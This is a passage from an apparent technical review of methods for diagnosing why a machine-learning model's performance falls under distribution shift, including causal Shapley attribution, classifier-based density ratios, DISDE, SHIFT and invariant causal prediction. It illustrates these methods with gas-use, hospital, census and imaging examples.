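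### Estimating the weights with two classifiers

Nobody has data on a mild winter with insulated homes, so the loss of 1.25 in the table has to come from reweighting. For a mixed distribution M and the source distribution P,

average loss under M = Σ M(x,y) · loss(x,y) = Σ P(x,y) · [M(x,y) / P(x,y)] · loss(x,y)

The last expression is an average over source cases, in which each case counts M(x,y) / P(x,y) times. M and P are both products of mechanisms, and any mechanism that keeps its source form appears in both and cancels. This leaves

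weight = product, over the changed mechanisms, of (target mechanism / source mechanism)

The analyst therefore needs only one ratio per mechanism and can multiply the relevant ratios for each combination. For the change in the weather, the ratio is exp(X − 0.5). A source day with X = 2 gets a weight of about 4.5, and a day with X = −1 gets a weight of about 0.2.

With real data the mechanisms are unknown. Zhang and colleagues avoid estimating them separately by training classifiers to tell the two datasets apart. They stack the source and target rows, label each row with its origin, and train a classifier to estimate the probability that a row z came from the target. By Bayes' rule,

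P(target | z) / P(source | z) = (target density of z / source density of z) · (number of target rows / number of source rows)

The left-hand side is the odds that the row came from the target. These odds equal the ratio of densities multiplied by a known factor that depends on the dataset sizes.

A mechanism is a conditional distribution, so its ratio takes two classifiers. The first uses the variable and its direct causes, and the second uses the causes alone:

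ratio for P(variable | its causes) = odds from the variable and its causes / odds from its causes

The dataset sizes cancel. If the variable has no causes in the graph, the relative size of the datasets takes the place of the second classifier. (The paper's appendix at one point describes a classifier that uses the variable without its causes, but the formula requires the causes without the variable.)

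Suppose the datasets are equally large and a household burned Y = 1 on a day with X = 2. An ideal classifier that used only the temperature would give an 82% probability that this day came from the target, or odds of 4.48. One that also used the gas reading would give 88%, or odds of 7.39. The ratio for P(Y|X) is then 7.39 / 4.48 = 1.65. The true mechanisms give the same ratio. The target rule predicts 1 and the source rule predicts 2, so a reading of 1 is exp(0.5) = 1.65 times as likely in the target as in the source.

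Zhang and colleagues train gradient-boosted trees as classifiers on 75% of the data and calculate the shares on the other 25%. They use at most twice as many classifiers as mechanisms. They calculate exact Shapley values for small graphs and approximate them for larger ones.

### What the shares guarantee and what they require

Zhang and colleagues prove that the shares have three properties if the weights are exact. The shares add up to the total change in loss. A mechanism's share is zero if the mechanism has not changed, or if its change does not affect the loss, alone or combined with other changes. Swapping the source and the target reverses the sign of every share without changing its size. The divergence does not have this last property.

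With estimated weights, unchanged mechanisms again tend to get small nonzero shares of the drop. The paper suggests, with an informal argument, that this error grows with the size of the other shifts and goes to zero as the weights become accurate.

Besides a known graph with every variable observed, and shifts that are independent changes to the mechanisms, the method has three requirements:

- The source must cover the target, as importance weighting always requires.
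- The loss must be an average over individual cases. Accuracy and squared error qualify. The area under the ROC curve, a common measure in medicine, doesn't, because it compares pairs of cases.
- The analyst needs outcomes from both datasets. Without outcomes from the target, there is no way to estimate the ratio for P(Y|X).

The need for outcomes is often the hardest to meet. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) point out in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* that outcomes in production are often late or missing, so teams monitor the inputs instead. They propose estimating how a shift in the inputs affects the model by reproducing that shift on baseline data whose outcomes are known.

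A team without target outcomes can also ask why the model's predictions changed, which is different from asking why its performance dropped. *ShapShift* (Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues, 2026) divides a change in the average prediction, such as a bank's loan approval rate, among changes in the make-up of the population. In the gas example, the average forecast rises from 0 to 1 entirely because of the weather, since the forecast doesn't depend on the insulation. An analyst who used this result to explain the extra loss would miss the main cause of that loss.

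### Tests with known answers

Zhang and colleagues first checked the method against their formulas for the linear case, using 10,000 samples from each environment. The estimates matched the formulas except for some variation, which they attributed to the weights.

They then simulated a yes-or-no outcome Y, a hidden group variable G that was closely associated with Y in the source, and three inputs. All three inputs carried some information about Y, and two of them also depended on G. A logistic regression trained on the inputs learned to rely on G indirectly, mostly through the third input. Its accuracy in the source was 87%.

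When the researchers changed only P(Y|G), or only the mechanism of the third input, the method assigned the whole change in accuracy to the right mechanism. When they changed P(Y|G) and also made the first input useless, the method assigned all of the loss to P(Y|G). This is reasonable because the model's coefficient for the first input was only 0.4, compared with 2.0 for the third. When they changed P(Y|G) and the mechanism of the third input together, the method assigned a substantial share to each, but the correct division is unknown.

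The second group of tests used images of handwritten digits, which the model had to classify as low or high. A quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, and each digit's colour matched its label 85% of the time, so colour predicted the label better than shape did. A network trained in the usual way relied on colour, while one trained to do well on its worst-performing group of images relied on shape.

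When the researchers changed the relation between colour and label, the first network's accuracy fell a lot, and the method attributed the entire drop to that mechanism. The same change hardly affected the second network. When they weakened the relation between shape and label instead, the second network's accuracy dropped sharply.

In the third group of tests, a classifier inferred gender from artificial photographs of faces. An image generator produced the faces from a graph of nine attributes, such as age, baldness and lipstick. The researchers altered between one and six of the nine mechanisms at random, 20 times for each number. They kept only the cases where accuracy changed by at least one percentage point, and checked whether the mechanisms with the largest shares of the change were the ones they had altered.

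| Mechanisms altered | Average score (± standard deviation) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 ± 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.72 ± 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.90 ± 0.16 |
| 4 | 0.85 ± 0.13 |
| 5 | 0.93 ± 0.10 |
| 6 | 0.91 ± 0.09 |

Zhang and colleagues note that a perfect score isn't the right goal, because some of the altered mechanisms don't affect the classifier and should get no share of the drop. The high scores at the bottom of the table are less impressive than they look, because picking six of the nine mechanisms at random would get two thirds of them right on average.

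A further experiment on the faces altered only two mechanisms, one for lipstick and one for a slightly open mouth. Accuracy fell by up to 6 percentage points, and the method attributed most of the drop to lipstick. This is plausible because lipstick had a correlation of −0.84 with the gender label, while an open mouth had almost none.

These tests are good evidence that the method finds the responsible mechanism when the causal graph is correct and data are plentiful. They are weaker evidence that it accurately measures each mechanism's share of the drop, because the researchers could check the shares against a known answer only in the linear case.

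### Tumour detection in five hospitals

Camelyon17 is a public collection of microscope images of tissue from five hospitals. The task is to decide whether the centre of an image contains tumour. Zhang and colleagues converted each image into a list of features with a network trained on everyday photographs. They then fitted a linear model for each hospital and tested it on the other four. Pathologists assign the labels by looking at the images, so the graph was image → label, with two mechanisms, P(X) and P(Y|X).

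The method assigned most of the drop in accuracy to P(X). If this is right, accuracy fell mainly because the images differed between hospitals, and differences in how pathologists label a given image mattered less. The true answer is unknown, but Zhang and colleagues point out that the result fits earlier work in which adapting models to unlabelled images made them more robust on this dataset. This is only indirect support, since adaptation could help for several reasons.

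The share attributed to P(X) also doesn't identify why the images changed. The graph treats the whole image as one variable, X, so P(X) changes if a laboratory stains its slides differently, buys a new scanner, or sees patients with more advanced tumours. The remedy for the first two is to standardise the images, while the third may require more training examples of advanced disease. The shares can't separate these causes, however much data the analyst has, because the graph has no separate mechanisms for them. Separating them would require a more detailed graph, with recorded variables for the staining protocol, the scanner and the patients. *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts* (Gordaliza, Molchanova and colleagues, 2025) provides part of this detail by separating how scans are acquired from how experts annotate them.

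If the features used to summarise the image omit a detail that pathologists use, a change in that detail can appear as a change in P(Y|X). So even the division between P(X) and P(Y|X) depends partly on how the analyst represents the image.

### Why the estimates are unstable

Importance weighting works badly when a few source cases have most of the weight. A common rule of thumb is to divide the number of cases by their average squared weight to get an effective number of cases. With exact weights for the colder winter, the effective number for 1,000 source days is about 368. It would be 18 if the mean temperature had moved by 2 units, and less than one if it had moved by 3.

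Multiplying weights reduces the effective sample size further. The weights for the insulation alone leave about 707 effective days out of 1,000, but multiplying them by the weights for the weather leaves only 35. With two mechanisms, the analyst can avoid this multiplication because changing both gives the target itself, where the analyst can measure the loss directly. With three or more mechanisms, some hypothetical combinations require multiplying weights.

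Zhang and colleagues measured the resulting errors in a linear example where the correct share of P(Y|X) was 0.169. The typical error, taken as the square root of their reported mean squared error, was about 0.18 with 1,000 cases, 0.12 with 10,000 and 0.04 with 50,000. With 1,000 cases, the error was as large as the share, even though the problem had only one input and one outcome. Their intensive-care study had only 250 cases from the target. Logistic regression did better than the boosted trees at 1,000 and 10,000 cases, but its error stopped shrinking because a linear classifier can't represent the difference between the two datasets.

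Zhang and colleagues suggest that more advanced density estimation might help. The density ratios used as weights are sensitive to small errors in the classifier that estimates them. With datasets of equal size, a probability of 0.98 gives a weight of 49, and 0.99 gives a weight of 99. Quintas-Martinez and colleagues therefore calibrate the classifier's probabilities on separate data, and also describe how to fit the ratio directly without a classifier. *Learning density ratios in causal inference using Bregman-Riesz regression* (2025) shows that each standard training objective for probabilistic classifiers corresponds to an objective for the ratio itself, so analysts can use existing software and choose which errors to penalise.

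*Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation* (2020) reports that classifiers often give severely inaccurate ratios when the datasets are far apart. Collecting more data is a very inefficient solution, because in the paper's experiments the sample size had to grow exponentially for the error to fall linearly. The paper instead builds a series of intermediate datasets between the source and the target, estimates the ratio for each small step, and multiplies the results. According to a later survey, *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (2026), every step adds its own estimation error.

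Better ratios solve only part of the problem, because the effective numbers of days above are tiny when the shift is large, even if the weights are exactly right. To depend less on the weights, the analyst can combine them with a regression that predicts the model's loss. Quintas-Martinez and colleagues use this combination to estimate the mean of an outcome. If the regression predicts the loss well, the weights have little left to correct, and a few very large weights distort the estimate less.

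Feng and colleagues use estimators of this kind to divide a performance gap among blocks of variables, with confidence intervals for the results. In their simulations, the 90% intervals included the true value close to 90% of the time as the samples grew, but intervals from uncorrected estimates did not. In the readmission study, the intervals showed that even 3,750 patients from each group were too few to tell which of the two leading diagnoses mattered more.

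## What can be diagnosed without a causal graph?

The methods described so far need a causal graph, which a team that has just noticed a drop in performance often doesn't have. Several statistical methods work without one. Bewley and colleagues compare methods by how much they assume. Zhang and colleagues' method requires a full graph, Feng and colleagues' hierarchical decomposition requires only a division of the inputs into two groups, and DISDE assumes even less.

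### Comparing losses on shared cases

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, introduced DISDE, short for distribution shift decomposition. It divides a drop in performance between changes in P(X) and changes in P(Y|X). The starting point is the conditional risk, which is the model's average loss among cases with the same inputs:

R_P(x) = average loss in the source when X = x

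R_Q(x) = average loss in the target when X = x

In the gas example, R_P(x) is 1 at every temperature, and R_Q(x) is 1 + 0.25x² because of the insulation.

The difference R_Q(x) − R_P(x) is the cost of the change in P(Y|X) for cases with inputs x. To get a single number, the analyst has to average this difference over some set of cases, and the two settings may have few cases in common. If a model learned only from people aged 25 or under, the source data can't show how its predictions would have fared for 50-year-olds there. Cai and colleagues therefore average over a shared distribution S, which concentrates on inputs that are common in both settings. With p(x) and q(x) as the source and target densities,

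s(x) ∝ p(x) · q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

Where one density is much smaller than the other, S follows the smaller one. The total change in loss is then the sum of three terms:

1. Source to S: average of R_P over S − average of R_P over the source.
2. Change in P(Y|X): average of R_Q − R_P over S.
3. S to target: average of R_Q over the target − average of R_Q over S.

The first term is large if the shared cases were already hard for the model in the source. The third is large if the model does badly on target cases that were rare or absent in the source.

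Cai and colleagues estimate the averages over S by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. If the two datasets are the same size, each source case's weight is proportional to the classifier's probability that it came from the target, and each target case's weight is proportional to the probability that it came from the source. A source case with a probability of 0.99 therefore gets a weight of 0.99 before rescaling, compared with 99 under ordinary importance weighting. For the colder winter, 1,000 days give an effective sample size of about 796, compared with 368 under ordinary weights. If the mean temperature had moved by 2 units, the effective sample size would be about 450, compared with 18.

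The drawback of this stability is that the second term describes only the shared cases. The three terms for the gas example are 0, 0.27 and 0.23, while the Shapley shares were 0.125 for the weather and 0.375 for the insulation. The third term is positive because R_Q already includes the insulation, which harms the forecast most on the coldest days. It does not measure the effect of the weather alone, since cold weather by itself would not have increased the loss. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that measuring one part of the input shift with R_P and the other with R_Q can be somewhat arbitrary.

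### What DISDE finds in census data and satellite images

Cai and colleagues trained random forests to predict from 2018 census data whether a person had a job. They tested three shifts, with the following losses of accuracy in percentage points:

| Training data → target | Source to S | Change in P(Y given X) | S to target |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Virginia → Maryland | 0.78 | 6.29 | 1.35 |
| Only people up to 25 → everyone | 0.23 | −0.01 | 17.21 |
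| Too many people up to 25 → everyone | 2.03 | 0.27 | 5.15 |

The model trained on West Virginia data was 70% accurate there and 61% accurate in Maryland. The standard errors of the three terms were 0.66, 0.97 and 0.68, so only the change in P(Y|X) was clearly different from zero. The researchers had created this shift by leaving education out of the inputs. People in Maryland tend to be more educated, and education affects employment, so people with the same recorded inputs had different chances of employment in the two states. When they added education and refitted the model on West Virginia data, its accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%.

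DISDE correctly identified a change in P(Y|X), but it didn't identify education as the variable missing from the data. Cai and colleagues expect an analyst to think of education from knowledge of the subject. The result doesn't mean that employers in Maryland treat the same person differently. A method that used a causal graph would have had the same difficulty, because it assumes every relevant variable is in the data.

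The two age tests show that the method can detect a pure input shift. The split between the two input terms is a less reliable guide to the remedy. Because the first term was larger in the last row than in the others, Cai and colleagues inferred that reweighting the existing data might be enough, and reweighting did raise accuracy from 69% to 80%. But the third term, which suggests collecting new data, was still more than twice as large as the first.

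The analyst can replace X with any summary of the data. Cai and colleagues did this to investigate why a correction called DANN had failed on satellite images. DANN trains a neural network to produce features that look alike in the source and the target. The task was to classify land use, with training images from before 2013 and target images from 2016 onwards. For an ordinary network, shifts in the features accounted for 7.44 points of lost accuracy, and the change in P(Y | features) for almost none. For DANN, the feature shifts accounted for only 1.74 points, but the change in P(Y | features) accounted for 5.29. DANN had made the features more alike, but images with similar features had different land uses in the two periods. The causal method couldn't have made this diagnosis, because nobody could draw a useful causal graph of the pixels.

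### Crediting individual variables

A large term for P(X) may still leave a team with dozens of inputs to investigate. Feng and colleagues ask the analyst to divide the inputs into baseline variables W, such as age and sex, and remaining inputs Z, such as diagnosis codes. The joint distribution is then

P(W) · P(Z | W) · P(Y | W, Z)

At the first level, the method replaces these three factors in order and records how much each replacement adds to the loss. At the second level, it attributes the changes in P(Z | W) and P(Y | W, Z) to individual variables in Z.

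The second level is harder because, without a graph, nobody knows what a shift in one diagnosis alone would look like, so Feng and colleagues have to guess. For changes in P(Z | W), they assume that the chosen variables come before the others in Z. The chosen variables then have their target distribution, while the distribution of the others given the chosen ones stays as it was in the source. For changes in P(Y | W, Z), they assume that a patient's new risk depends only on the patient's old risk, the baseline variables and the chosen variables.

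They then score each guess by how well it reproduces the changes in loss across different kinds of cases:

score = 1 − average of (change under the guess − actual change)² / average of (actual change)²

Suppose the shift in diagnoses raises a model's error rate by 10 percentage points among younger patients and 30 among older ones, with equal numbers of each. A shift in diagnosis A alone would raise it by 10 points among younger patients and 20 among older ones, and a shift in diagnosis B alone by 30 and 10. A scores 0.9. B scores 0.2, even though it reproduces the average increase of 20 points, because it puts the larger increase among younger patients instead of older ones. Shapley values turn the scores for sets of variables into one score per variable, measured as a share of variation explained rather than in percentage points of accuracy.

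In one simulation, Z₁ affected Z₂, and only the distribution of Z₁ changed. This method gave Z₁ the higher score. An older method that uses only the average loss under each guess ranked Z₂ higher, although the mechanism of Z₂ had not changed.

To get valid confidence intervals for shifts in the outcome, Feng and colleagues sort the old risks into 20 bins, because the exact definition isn't smooth enough for the usual theory. They also estimate scores for only a sample of the possible sets of variables and widen the intervals to allow for the sampling.

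In the readmission study, the first level showed that the fall in accuracy was mainly due to the inputs. Drug-related diagnoses stood out at the second level, and clinicians suggested this was because over 80% of the hospital's heart-failure patients reported current or past substance use. A second study examined a model that predicts whether people have public health insurance. Its accuracy fell from 84% in Nebraska to 66% in Louisiana. The main cause was a change in P(Y | W, Z), and annual income scored significantly higher than any other variable. The researchers suggest that the cost of living may differ between the states, but they didn't test this explanation.

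### Looking for the people a model fails

Singh and colleagues developed a method called SHIFT to detect performance declines that an average can hide. The user first chooses the smallest group and the smallest decline that would matter in practice. SHIFT then tests whether a change in P(X) has caused a larger decline in any group of at least that size, and does the same for P(Y|X). It uses one part of the data to find the group most likely to be affected and the rest to check whether the decline is real.

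If the first stage finds such a group, the second tests possible explanations. For each candidate variable or set of variables, the null hypothesis is that a shift in it alone explains the decline in every sufficiently large group, up to the chosen tolerance. SHIFT flags the candidate if the test does *not* reject this hypothesis. With enough data, a candidate that matches the true shift goes unflagged at most 5% of the time. But with a small dataset, the test has little power to reject anything, so wrong candidates can also be flagged. A flag means that the data haven't ruled the candidate out, which is weaker than evidence that it is responsible.

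In simulations with 8,000 cases from each setting, a shift affected only people with extreme values of one input. When the shift changed P(Y|X), SHIFT detected it in 56% of datasets, while two general tests for differences between distributions detected it in 26% and 6%. When it changed the inputs, SHIFT detected it in 94%, compared with 0% and 46%. In another simulation, two inputs shifted, but one had no effect on the outcome and the model didn't use it. SHIFT flagged only the relevant input, while all three comparison methods flagged both. This is partly because those methods test for any shift, harmful or not.

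Singh and colleagues also studied insurance predictions in Nebraska and Louisiana. Accuracy fell by 13.7% on average, but by 19.4% in a group that made up about half of the Louisiana data. They sorted the 34 inputs into five categories, and SHIFT flagged demographics as a possible explanation for both types of shift. Another method flagged only the employment variables on the same data, and the hierarchical decomposition had picked out income on similar data. These answers don't strictly contradict one another. For example, Feng and colleagues treated age, sex and race as baseline variables, which the second level of their decomposition doesn't score, so it couldn't have flagged them. But a team that used only one of these methods could easily mistake its answer for the only cause.

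When Singh and colleagues updated the model only for the affected group and only with respect to demographics, its area under the ROC curve rose from 69.2% to 74.8%. Retraining it for everyone on all variables gave 73.0%. The confidence intervals of the two updates overlap, so this is modest evidence that the diagnosis helped.

The hospital study is more persuasive. A readmission model was moved from an academic hospital, with 7,468 cases, to a safety-net hospital, with 6,515. Its accuracy fell by 6.1% on average and by 15.4% in a group that made up 41.8% of the new hospital's data. Of the 27 inputs, the number of emergency-department visits ranked highest for changes in both P(X) and P(Y|X), which suggested to Singh and colleagues that the variable's definition had changed. They checked how each hospital extracted its data and found that the two counted visits differently. After they corrected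 the count, the covariate test no longer showed a significant decline in any group.

### Do shifts in unlabelled data track performance?

DISDE, the hierarchical decomposition and SHIFT all need outcomes from the target. Without those outcomes, teams can only monitor the inputs and predictions, which can raise false alarms or miss real increases in loss. In the gas example, a change in the weather alone would set off the monitors without affecting the loss. A change in insulation alone would raise the loss but leave the temperatures and forecasts unchanged.

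Two recent tests show the second kind of failure. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) disturbed the inputs of a credit-risk model, then repeated the test while also flipping 2% to 20% of the loan-default labels. Label-free measures don't use the labels, so every one was necessarily identical in both versions. In *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026), a classifier's precision, the share of its positive predictions that are correct, fell from 0.78 to below 0.70. Monitors on its 22 inputs gave only occasional alerts, which didn't track the size of the drift.

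The failure isn't inevitable, because real changes often affect the inputs and the outcome together. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment* covers 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. Monitoring without labels detected shifts including changes in demographics, admission sources and laboratory tests. Updating the model when the monitor detected drift significantly improved the model's performance during the COVID-19 pandemic.

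Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts as an Early Indicator*, tested the connection directly. They used MIMIC-IV, a database of patient records from a Boston hospital, with 239,246 admissions between 2008 and 2019. They trained models on each year's data to predict death in hospital, then tested them on every year. Separately, they measured how much the data differed between years and drew a map on which similar years lie close together.

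Sorting the years into two groups by their data gave 2008–2014 and 2015–2019. Sorting them by model performance gave 2008–2013 and 2014–2019 for one measure, the share of deaths that a random forest correctly predicted. Fisher's exact test, which checks whether two groupings are associated, gave P values of 0.02 or 0.03 for all but one of the comparisons. The break likely occurred because hospitals replaced ICD-9 diagnosis codes with ICD-10 in 2015. Models generally did better when their training and test years used the same coding system.

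This is much weaker evidence than the P values suggest. The test treats the twelve years as independent, but neighbouring years resemble each other and there was only one event. If the data break after 2014, the test gives P < 0.05 for a break in performance after any year from 2012 to 2016. Those are five of the eleven possible positions, so an unrelated break would have a good chance of looking significant. Anonymisation also makes the dates uncertain by up to a year, although Fernández-Narro and colleagues reached the same main conclusions with three-year periods. Only their analysis of P(X) works without labels, since they used the recorded deaths to find changes in P(Y|X).

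The study shows that a large change in how a hospital records its data can be visible before anyone trains a model, but not that the size of a shift predicts the size of a drop in performance. *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, which concerns chest X-rays, likewise warns against treating every detectable shift as harmful. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* adds that steady performance is a poor sign that the data haven't changed.

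### What the missing arrows cost

Splitting a shift into changes in P(X) and P(Y|X) can misidentify what changed when the shift is anticausal. In the earlier example where infections became more severe, the model's conditional risk is 0.50 in the source and 0.75 in the target at every value of the blood marker. DISDE would therefore attribute the entire increase in risk to P(Y|X), although P(Y) is the only mechanism that changed.

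Cai and colleagues suggest avoiding this problem by using Y in place of X. The analyst then compares losses among cases with the same outcome, finds no change, and correctly assigns the whole loss to P(Y). But both decompositions are arithmetically valid. The reason to prefer the second is that the infection causes the marker, and an analyst who knows this already knows the important part of the causal graph.

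A variable can also account for a decline without having caused it. Singh and colleagues found that their covariate test could flag inputs that are unrelated to the loss. Suppose the affected group is everyone who is over 70 or has made many emergency visits. Within that group, all the younger patients have made many visits, so age and visits are correlated even if they are unrelated in the whole population. Singh and colleagues reduce the problem by first removing inputs that are uncorrelated with the loss.

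An explanation can also account for nearly all of a shift without identifying its cause. Bewley and colleagues studied a random forest whose average predicted rate of breast cancer was 25.3 points lower for later cases than for those from January 1989. They tried to explain the difference with each of the forest's 100 trees. Using the best tree, they left only 0.4% of the difference unexplained and attributed most of the fall to a single change, a higher proportion of cases with normal-looking nucleoli (structures inside the cell nucleus). This doesn't show whether the patients had changed or the clinic had started to refer different ones.

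Defenders of these methods reply that a full causal graph is rarely available, and that any method that depends on one inherits its errors. Feng and colleagues add that strong assumptions make the existing methods difficult to apply, and can lead to unintuitive results when the assumptions are wrong. Singh and colleagues emphasise that SHIFT tests whether each candidate explanation fits the data. This is an advantage over attribution with a wrong graph, which may give no warning of the error.

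Methods that don't require a causal graph are useful in the first stage of an investigation. They still rely on some causal guesses, such as which inputs come first, but a wrong guess does less harm when the result is a shortlist for an expert to check. In the hospital study, SHIFT ranked the number of emergency visits above the other 26 inputs without explaining why it had changed. The researchers could then find the fault by reading how each hospital had extracted its data. The same ranking would have been a poor basis for retraining the model automatically.

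## Where does the causal graph come from, and what if it is wrong?

An analyst who wants more than a short list of possible causes needs a causal graph. Experts can draw one from their knowledge of the subject, or an algorithm can infer part of one from a single dataset. Comparing data from several environments can often resolve arrows that a single dataset leaves ambiguous. Many graphs used in practice combine these sources, as Budhathoki and colleagues' income graph did.

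Experts are most reliable about arrows that follow from timing or procedure. Age can affect blood pressure but not the reverse, and a laboratory result can't affect the sample it came from. Experts are less reliable about which arrows to leave out. Leaving out an arrow is a stronger claim than drawing one, because it means one variable has no direct effect on the other.

### What one dataset can settle

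Causal discovery algorithms infer a graph from data, many by testing which variables are independent of each other. In the chain smoking → lung cancer → weight loss, smokers lose weight more often than non-smokers. But among people with lung cancer, or among people without it, smokers are no more likely to lose weight than non-smokers. The reversed chain implies the same pattern, and so does a graph in which cancer causes both smoking and weight loss. If smoking and weight loss were separate causes of cancer, they would be unrelated in the whole population but related among people with the same diagnosis. Independence tests can therefore rule out this last graph, but they can't distinguish the other three, however many patients the data cover.

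Researchers call such a set of indistinguishable graphs a Markov equivalence class. If every pair of variables is directly connected, as in the income graph, there are no independences to help tell the graphs apart. With three variables, all six such graphs fit equally well, so Budhathoki and colleagues could not have used independence tests to find the direction of any arrow. Some algorithms can infer more directions by assuming a particular form for the mechanisms, but that form may be wrong.

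Even this partial result assumes that the data include every common cause of the recorded variables, and that no independence arises by coincidence, as it would if two effects cancelled exactly. The second assumption is called faithfulness.

### A shift as evidence about the graph

More environments help because a wrong arrow makes one change look like several. In the earlier example of two clinics with different rates of lung cancer, if the arrow runs from cancer to weight loss, only P(cancer) differs between the clinics. If the arrow is reversed, the proportion of patients who have lost weight differs (6% and 10.5%), and so does the probability of cancer among patients who have lost weight.

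*Causal Discovery in Heterogeneous Environments Under the Sparse Mechanism Shift Hypothesis* (Perry, von Kügelgen and Schölkopf, 2022) proves that, for any cause and effect under faithfulness, a change in either mechanism changes both factors of the joint distribution when it is factorized in the wrong causal direction. So if exactly one mechanism has changed, the correct direction is the one that shows a single change. If both have changed, each direction shows two changes, and comparing them doesn't reveal which is correct.

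In larger graphs, the correct factorisation never shows more changes than a wrong one, but it can tie. For the three graphs that one dataset could not separate, the number of factors that change is:

| Mechanism that really changed | Smoking → cancer → weight loss (correct) | Smoking ← cancer → weight loss | Smoking ← cancer ← weight loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(smoking) | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| P(cancer given smoking) | 1 | 2 | 3 |
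| P(weight loss given cancer) | 1 | 1 | 2 |

A change in smoking habits or in how smoking affects cancer would identify the whole graph. Earlier screening, which alters P(weight loss | cancer), would rule out only the reversed chain.

Perry and colleagues turn the count into a score for each candidate graph G:

score(G) = number of times, over all pairs of environments and all variables, that P(variable | its causes in G) differs between the pair

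The analyst chooses the graph with the lowest score. Comparing environments in pairs matters because two neighbouring months may differ in only one mechanism. Over a year, every mechanism may change at least once, so a test on all twelve months together could find changes in all of them.

The researchers also give a lower bound on the probability that the correct graph has the lowest score outright. In the simple case where every mechanism differs between two environments with the same probability ρ, the bound is

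1 − K · (1 − ρ(1 − ρ))^(n/2)

for K graphs in the equivalence class and an even number n of environments. With the three graphs above and ρ = 0.5, a 95% guarantee takes 30 environments. With ρ = 0.1 it takes 88, because most pairs of environments then show no change in the mechanism of interest. It also takes 88 with ρ = 0.9, because too much changes at once. The bound is pessimistic, since it uses only n/2 separate pairs out of all the possible ones, but few teams have data from even 30 hospitals.

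In simulations with six variables and a perfect test for changes, the pairwise score recovered the entire graph once there were enough environments, while a method that pooled the environments identified the graph only up to its equivalence class. On measurements of 11 proteins under nine experimental conditions, a single graph had the lowest score, and most of its arrows matched the accepted network. The direction of the other arrows is also uncertain in the literature.

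The sparse-change assumption is hard to verify. Perry and colleagues call it a hypothesis about causal systems, "not a fact". They add that the method may still work when many mechanisms change, if only a few of the changes are large enough to detect.

Diagnosis can also be circular. Suppose an analyst has only a source and a target, picks the graph that makes the fewest mechanisms change, and then reports that few mechanisms changed. The choice of graph guaranteed that conclusion. It would be better to learn the graph from other environments, such as earlier months or other hospitals, and then apply it to the shift being diagnosed.

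### Invariant causal prediction

A team may not need the whole graph if it can find the direct causes of the outcome. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, use the fact that P(Y | direct causes of Y) stays the same when interventions affect other variables. Their procedure has three steps:

1. For every possible set of inputs, including the empty set, test whether the relation between those inputs and Y is the same in all environments.
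2. Discard the sets that fail the test.
3. Report only the inputs that appear in every remaining set.

One version of the test fits a single regression to all the data, then checks whether its errors have the same mean and variance in each environment.

If each test wrongly rejects a valid set at most 5% of the time, then with probability at least 95%, every input the procedure reports is a direct cause of Y. This is because the set of true causes passes its test at least 95% of the time, and whenever it does, it contains all the reported inputs. The analyst doesn't need to assume faithfulness or know which variables the interventions affected.

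Here is what the procedure would do with plenty of data on the lung cancer chain, with cancer as the outcome and a different mechanism changing between two environments in each column:

| Set of inputs | P(smoking) changes | P(weight loss given cancer) changes | P(cancer given smoking) changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Discard | Keep | Discard |
| Smoking | Keep | Keep | Discard |
| Weight loss | Discard | Discard | Discard |
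| Both | Keep | Discard | Discard |
| Reported causes | Smoking | None | No set remains |

The middle column shows that the procedure's caution can keep it from identifying any causes. The cancer rate is the same in both environments, so the empty set passes, and no input can appear in every remaining set. The same happens when there is only one environment. More varied environments can only add to the causes the procedure can identify, but each one needs enough data for the tests. The number of sets is also an obstacle, since 20 inputs have 1,048,576 subsets.

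A team with one dataset can create environments by splitting it, for instance by year of admission, as long as the splitting variable is not an effect of the outcome. If the outcome is cancer, splitting patients by cancer treatment would break this rule.

The last column shows the most serious problem for diagnosis. Peters and colleagues assume that no intervention acts on the outcome's own mechanism or on a hidden confounder, but a team investigating a drop in performance often wants to know whether such an intervention has occurred. If one has, then with enough data every set fails the test, and the team at least learns that an assumption is wrong. With little data, a wrong set may pass by chance, and the procedure may report its members as causes without the 95% guarantee.

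Applying the procedure to each variable in turn doesn't produce the whole graph either, because, as Perry and colleagues point out, this would require every mechanism to be invariant, leaving no changes to learn from.

A set of predictors that passes an invariance test in five hospitals may fail in a sixth. Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2018) stress in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning* that the training data cannot show whether an invariance extends to a new environment. If outcomes from that environment are available, the analyst can test the invariance there too.

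### How a wrong graph spreads the blame

In the gas example, suppose that only the insulation changes and the winter is no colder than before. The loss of the forecast f(X) = X rises from 1.00 to 1.25. Shapley attribution gives these shares under the correct graph and under the reversed one:

| Graph | Shares of the extra loss |
|---|---|
| X → Y (correct) | P(X): 0.00, P(Y given X): +0.25 |
| Y → X (wrong) | P(Y): −0.23, P(X given Y): +0.48 |

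The wrong graph splits one harmful change into a helpful change and a harmful one that is almost twice as large as the total. Nobody would think that gas use causes the weather, but it is easy to reverse cause and effect in the same way with a disease and a blood marker.

Zhang and colleagues, who found a similar split in their simulation, suggest that such an attribution may still be meaningful, though less succinct. But it is little help in choosing a repair, because neither share corresponds to a process that somebody could inspect or fix.

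They also tested two crude substitutes for a graph. One treats the variables as unrelated and uses each one's distribution separately. On the lung cancer chain, a fall in smoking would count as three changes, because cancer and weight loss become rarer too. In the simulation with a hidden group, this approach gave large shares to the distribution of the third input. That distribution changes whenever the relation between group and outcome changes, even if the input's own mechanism stays the same.

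On the coloured digits, the same approach missed the cause, which was a change in the relation between colour and label. The two labels were equally common, so half of the images had each colour no matter how closely colour followed the label. The distribution of colour therefore stayed the same, and the approach attributed none of the drop to it.

The other substitute uses the distribution of each variable given all the others, which does not match any causal graph without cycles. The resulting shares were noisy, especially when two mechanisms had changed, but the largest share usually went to the right variable.

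### A change in something nobody recorded

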